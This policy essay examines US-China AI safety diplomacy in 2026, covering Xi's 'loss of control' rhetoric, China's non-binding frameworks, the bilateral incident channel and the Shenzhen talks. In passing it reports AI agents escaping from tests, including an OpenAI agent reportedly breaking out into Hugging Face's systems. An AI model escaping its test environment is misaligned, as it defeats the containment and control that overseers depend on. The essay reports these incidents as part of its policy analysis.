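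If Xi's words had constrained his regulators, the idea of losing control of AI should have appeared in his speeches before it appeared in their guidance. The general theme of control fits that order, since Beijing's 2023 Initiative came before all three frameworks, and in April 2025 Xi asked the Politburo for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the drafters described machines seizing control in 2024, and Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute, knew of no case before July 2026 in which Xi had applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI specifically. Given these dates, Xi may have learned the phrase from the experts.

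The frameworks are not binding, so developers face no fine for ignoring them and regulators gain no new power to stop a release. Binding law has changed much less. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commit the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks and supervision of AI safety, but they set no test that a model must pass. China's cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

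Chinese guidance can become more binding over time. The chatbot standards of 2025 grew out of a technical document from early 2024, and in practice a company now has to meet them before it may offer a chatbot to the public. These standards cover content, which the party has policed for decades. A comparable rule on loss of control might require a developer to stop a model within ten seconds in each of a thousand trials, including some in the middle of a long task, and forbid release after a single failure. No requirement of this kind is known to have followed from Xi's speeches or from the frameworks.

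Even if China introduced such a test in 2027, Xi's words would not be the only plausible explanation. Chinese models are now much closer to the frontier, so regulators have more to fear from domestic AI. The best evidence that his words mattered would be a dispute in which a ministry that favoured faster development tried to block the test and lost because a regulator quoted Xi. Such disputes rarely become public in China.

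### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and no more before 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

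China's commerce ministry said officials held the first session that September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology site, places the talks on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, where Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the American trade representative for eight hours. Bessent said the next round would be in Shenzhen in November and that he wanted agreement on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)).

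The leaders confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' nearly identical texts together. Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says it will meet "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but Xi was still calling it artificial intelligence in Shenzhen.

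The missing details matter more than the name. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report through the channel and what each side would have to disclose. Bessent had described the threshold as a serious threat to national security, and Huxiu's commentator thought the hardest question was who would decide whether an incident met it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and its developer shut it down within an hour, Washington could call that a commercial matter and keep quiet, and Beijing could not show that Washington had broken the agreement.

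The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article carried an Associated Press report that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

### The November session

By late October, the United States and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result to announce in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected US and Chinese officials to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in charge. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech, and also reported that Trump had said in September that he was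 reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful on the same day. He said officials had talked "at a technical level" and heard each other's views, but that "we don't have anything to announce on it" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Three days later, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that a scandal over the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had raised tensions, but that the session was still expected just before the leaders met. On 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

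As of early December, neither government is known to have announced that the session took place. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit mentions neither a session nor the channel. It says the two sides will draw up an action plan for relations in general. Bessent praised the understanding on military decisions when he returned, but Reuters reported nothing from him about an exchange on testing. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

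Officials may well have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, since Rubio's remark shows that they had already held unannounced talks. If they did, no one has published an agreed test, a list of incidents or a telephone number from the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so the work could resume quickly.

The September promise had a date, which usually helps critics, but nobody seems to have objected when November ended without the session. The two governments made the promise to each other, so if both failed to keep it, neither has much reason to complain. Each can also blame the other, which would leave outsiders unsure whom to criticise.

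### What brought the talks about

Earlier statements are one possible cause of the 2026 talks, but several other things happened at about the same time.

| Step by the two governments | What else had happened |
|---|---|
| May: leaders agree to open a dialogue | In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability |
| 20 September: first session, within trade talks | AI agents had escaped from tests over the summer, and on 18 September CNN reported an American military near-miss |
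| 25–26 September: dialogue and incident channel announced | The leaders were finishing a state visit and needed results to announce |
| 10 November: Bessent speaks of testing before release | American officials had been getting early access to new models since June |
| 19 November: Shenzhen summit | Three days earlier Washington had moved to tighten chip controls |

The near-miss came in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. According to Huxiu's account of a CNN report, intelligence analysts at American special operations command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. Huxiu's commentator points out that the story appeared on the 18th, the talks took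 place on the 20th and the agreement came on the 26th, but admits that neither government has connected these events.

The close dates suggest a connection, but Trump and Xi had agreed in May to talk about AI, four months before the public heard about the ship. American officials must have known about it earlier, and it may have influenced them. It is unclear whether Chinese officials knew, because a foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the matter. The incidents explain the reporting channel better than they explain the dialogue, since a government that nearly boarded a ship because of a chatbot's mistake can see why it might need to call Beijing.

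Xiao makes the same case with another incident. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. Both governments could learn from this incident without taking any speech seriously.

American policy on testing changed before the diplomacy did. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis that October called the result a licensing system in practice.

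The June order moved American policy back toward testing, a large change for an administration that had begun by revoking Biden's reporting rules. No one is known to have brought about this change by citing the Bletchley Declaration or the American resolution of 2024 to Trump's officials, though it is the kind of change that rhetorical entrapment could produce. Xiao describes the order and an accompanying presidential memorandum as placing AI safety "firmly within a national security framework", with cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and military uses at the centre. A model that could break into banks would have worried the White House even if Biden had never spoken about AI. The change came two months after Anthropic's announcement and two and a half years after Bletchley.

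By the time of Bessent's speech in November, the United States was testing models before release and had methods to compare, so he could offer to exchange them. The policy came before the diplomatic language, which is the opposite of what entrapment predicts.

Between May and November, each statement still made the next meeting a little harder to skip. On 24 July, after Trump said that he and Xi would discuss AI, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)). In Washington in September, Xi said the two sides could "continue" their AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Both leaders had agreed in May to talk, so they would have looked careless if they had met again with nothing arranged.

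The 2026 talks don't meet the test of a reluctant government giving way, because neither Trump nor Xi had to give up something he wanted. Trump objects to guardrails on American companies, but an incident channel imposes none, and Xi has asked for dialogue since 2023. The talks would come closer to meeting the test if Washington had to report an embarrassing failure by an American company and did so because it had promised to.

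### Who quotes the promises, and what answer they get

Xiao is one of the few writers who has compared both governments' words with their conduct. She quotes Xi's Shanghai speech and describes the June order, then argues that each government contradicts itself. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it widens sanctions and export controls on Chinese AI. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has published no agenda for them. She criticizes Beijing more gently than Washington, and does not ask why Xi's call for laws and early warning has put no new duty on Chinese developers.

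Her position helps explain the tone. Since 2019, her centre has held Track II talks (unofficial meetings between scholars and former officials) on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Participants need both governments to keep letting them meet, and Xiao writes that researchers worry joining these talks could make later travel harder. Participants can remind an official of a promise, but they have much to lose by accusing him of hypocrisy.

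Xiao suggested that agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI, and three weeks later the two governments announced their incident channel. Bessent had already been working on the channel, so her article probably didn't cause it, although years of Track II meetings may have made the idea familiar to both sides. Xiao also asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

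Chinese state media have been blunter about the incident channel. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the arrangement could not remain a verbal agreement. It asked which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if they fail to report. Chinese negotiators told the account that they had too little time in September and planned to discuss specifics in November, but no public answer has followed.

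Abiri, writing in Caixin, called the September agreement a good first step. He argued that because a warning comes only after something has gone wrong, the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He considers an American idea that has become policy an obstacle to this. Brookings similarly turned from the promise to the next step when it advertised a discussion on 23 November of how the two countries were "moving forward" (Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)).

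Company heads have mostly cited the danger itself rather than governments' past promises. Xiao quotes Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who wrote in July that "urgent action is needed" on risks that may arise as AI approaches human ability. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made similar appeals to the UN Security Council in September. Executives who need government contracts and export permits have little to gain from reminding a president of a broken promise, and the reminder would not embarrass a president who thinks the danger is a hoax.

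British campaigners are in a stronger position than their counterparts in Washington and Beijing because Labour promised them a law in writing. In Washington and Beijing, people who quote official statements mostly use them to ask for another meeting, a definition or a contact point. Rhetorical coercion, as Krebs and Jackson describe it, works when an opponent runs out of acceptable replies, but so far hardly anyone has pressed these governments to reply.

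Bessent may get the most use out of Trump's words. In November he could tell his New York audience that the two leaders had already agreed on an alert system, although Trump had publicly mocked talk of AI catastrophe. A colleague who wanted to cancel the talks would then have had to oppose something the president himself had agreed to. Such a dispute is plausible, since Bessent has disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but there is no record of Bessent using the agreement in private to defend the talks.

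### Promises that make safety measures harder

A government's public promises could also push it toward less safe policies. Xi, for example, has promised to share open-source AI with the rest of the world, and many developing countries have built their plans on free Chinese models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download it, run it on private computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall the model after discovering a dangerous flaw.

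A serious attempt to prevent loss of control might therefore require Beijing to keep its most capable models closed. Beijing may face this choice soon, since Xiao notes that the latest open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the American frontier. It would have to neglect its promise to prevent loss of control or break its promise to share models. Breaking the promise to share would draw more criticism, because an African government that lost access to a model its hospitals used would notice immediately and complain, while few people would know if Beijing released a risky model and nothing went wrong.

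The inequality can illustrate this imbalance, again with invented numbers. Suppose the chance that someone confronts Beijing for neglecting human control is 30 percent, excuses remove 80 percent of the blame, and full exposure would lose Beijing 30 units of whatever it values. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 1.8. For breaking the promise of openness, suppose the chance of a complaint is 90 percent, excuses remove 40 percent of the blame, and full exposure would lose it 40 units. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 40 = 21.6. Closing the model would have to bring Beijing about 20 units (21.6 − 1.8) of safety or other benefits to be worth doing. If officials gave friendly governments supervised access, and this raised the share of blame removed to 80 percent, the figure would fall to 5.4.

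Xi's promise does not yet constrain Chinese policy. If Beijing limited foreign access to Chinese open models, it could defend the limits as a response to American sanctions. Chinese companies also publish their models to win users abroad, and would lobby to keep doing so even if Xi had promised nothing, though his promise gives them a respectable argument.

Trump's vows work against safety rules more directly. At the Shenzhen meetings he again opposed global regulation while Xi asked for coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He can't easily sign a treaty limiting AI after calling such efforts a globalist scheme, and supporters who oppose regulation would quote him if he tried. He wants their approval, so *h*, what he would lose if exposed without an excuse, is much larger here than it was when he dropped Biden's commitments.

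The events of June show that a government can stray far from such vows. An administration that opposed AI regulation made a company withdraw two models, and neither Trump's supporters nor the industry is known to have punished him for the contradiction. His officials could use national security as an excuse, and they called the testing framework voluntary. The vow may still have influenced the form of the policy. Officials who can't admit to regulating AI are likely to prefer export controls and private requests to a published rule with a clear test. The lack of a suitable law also explains some of this, since a president can't create a full licensing system alone.

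The form of a policy affects how easily critics can later hold the government to its words. If Congress had required companies to pass a named shutdown test, critics could ask whether a given model had passed. Under the June framework, officials instead decide case by case, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works.
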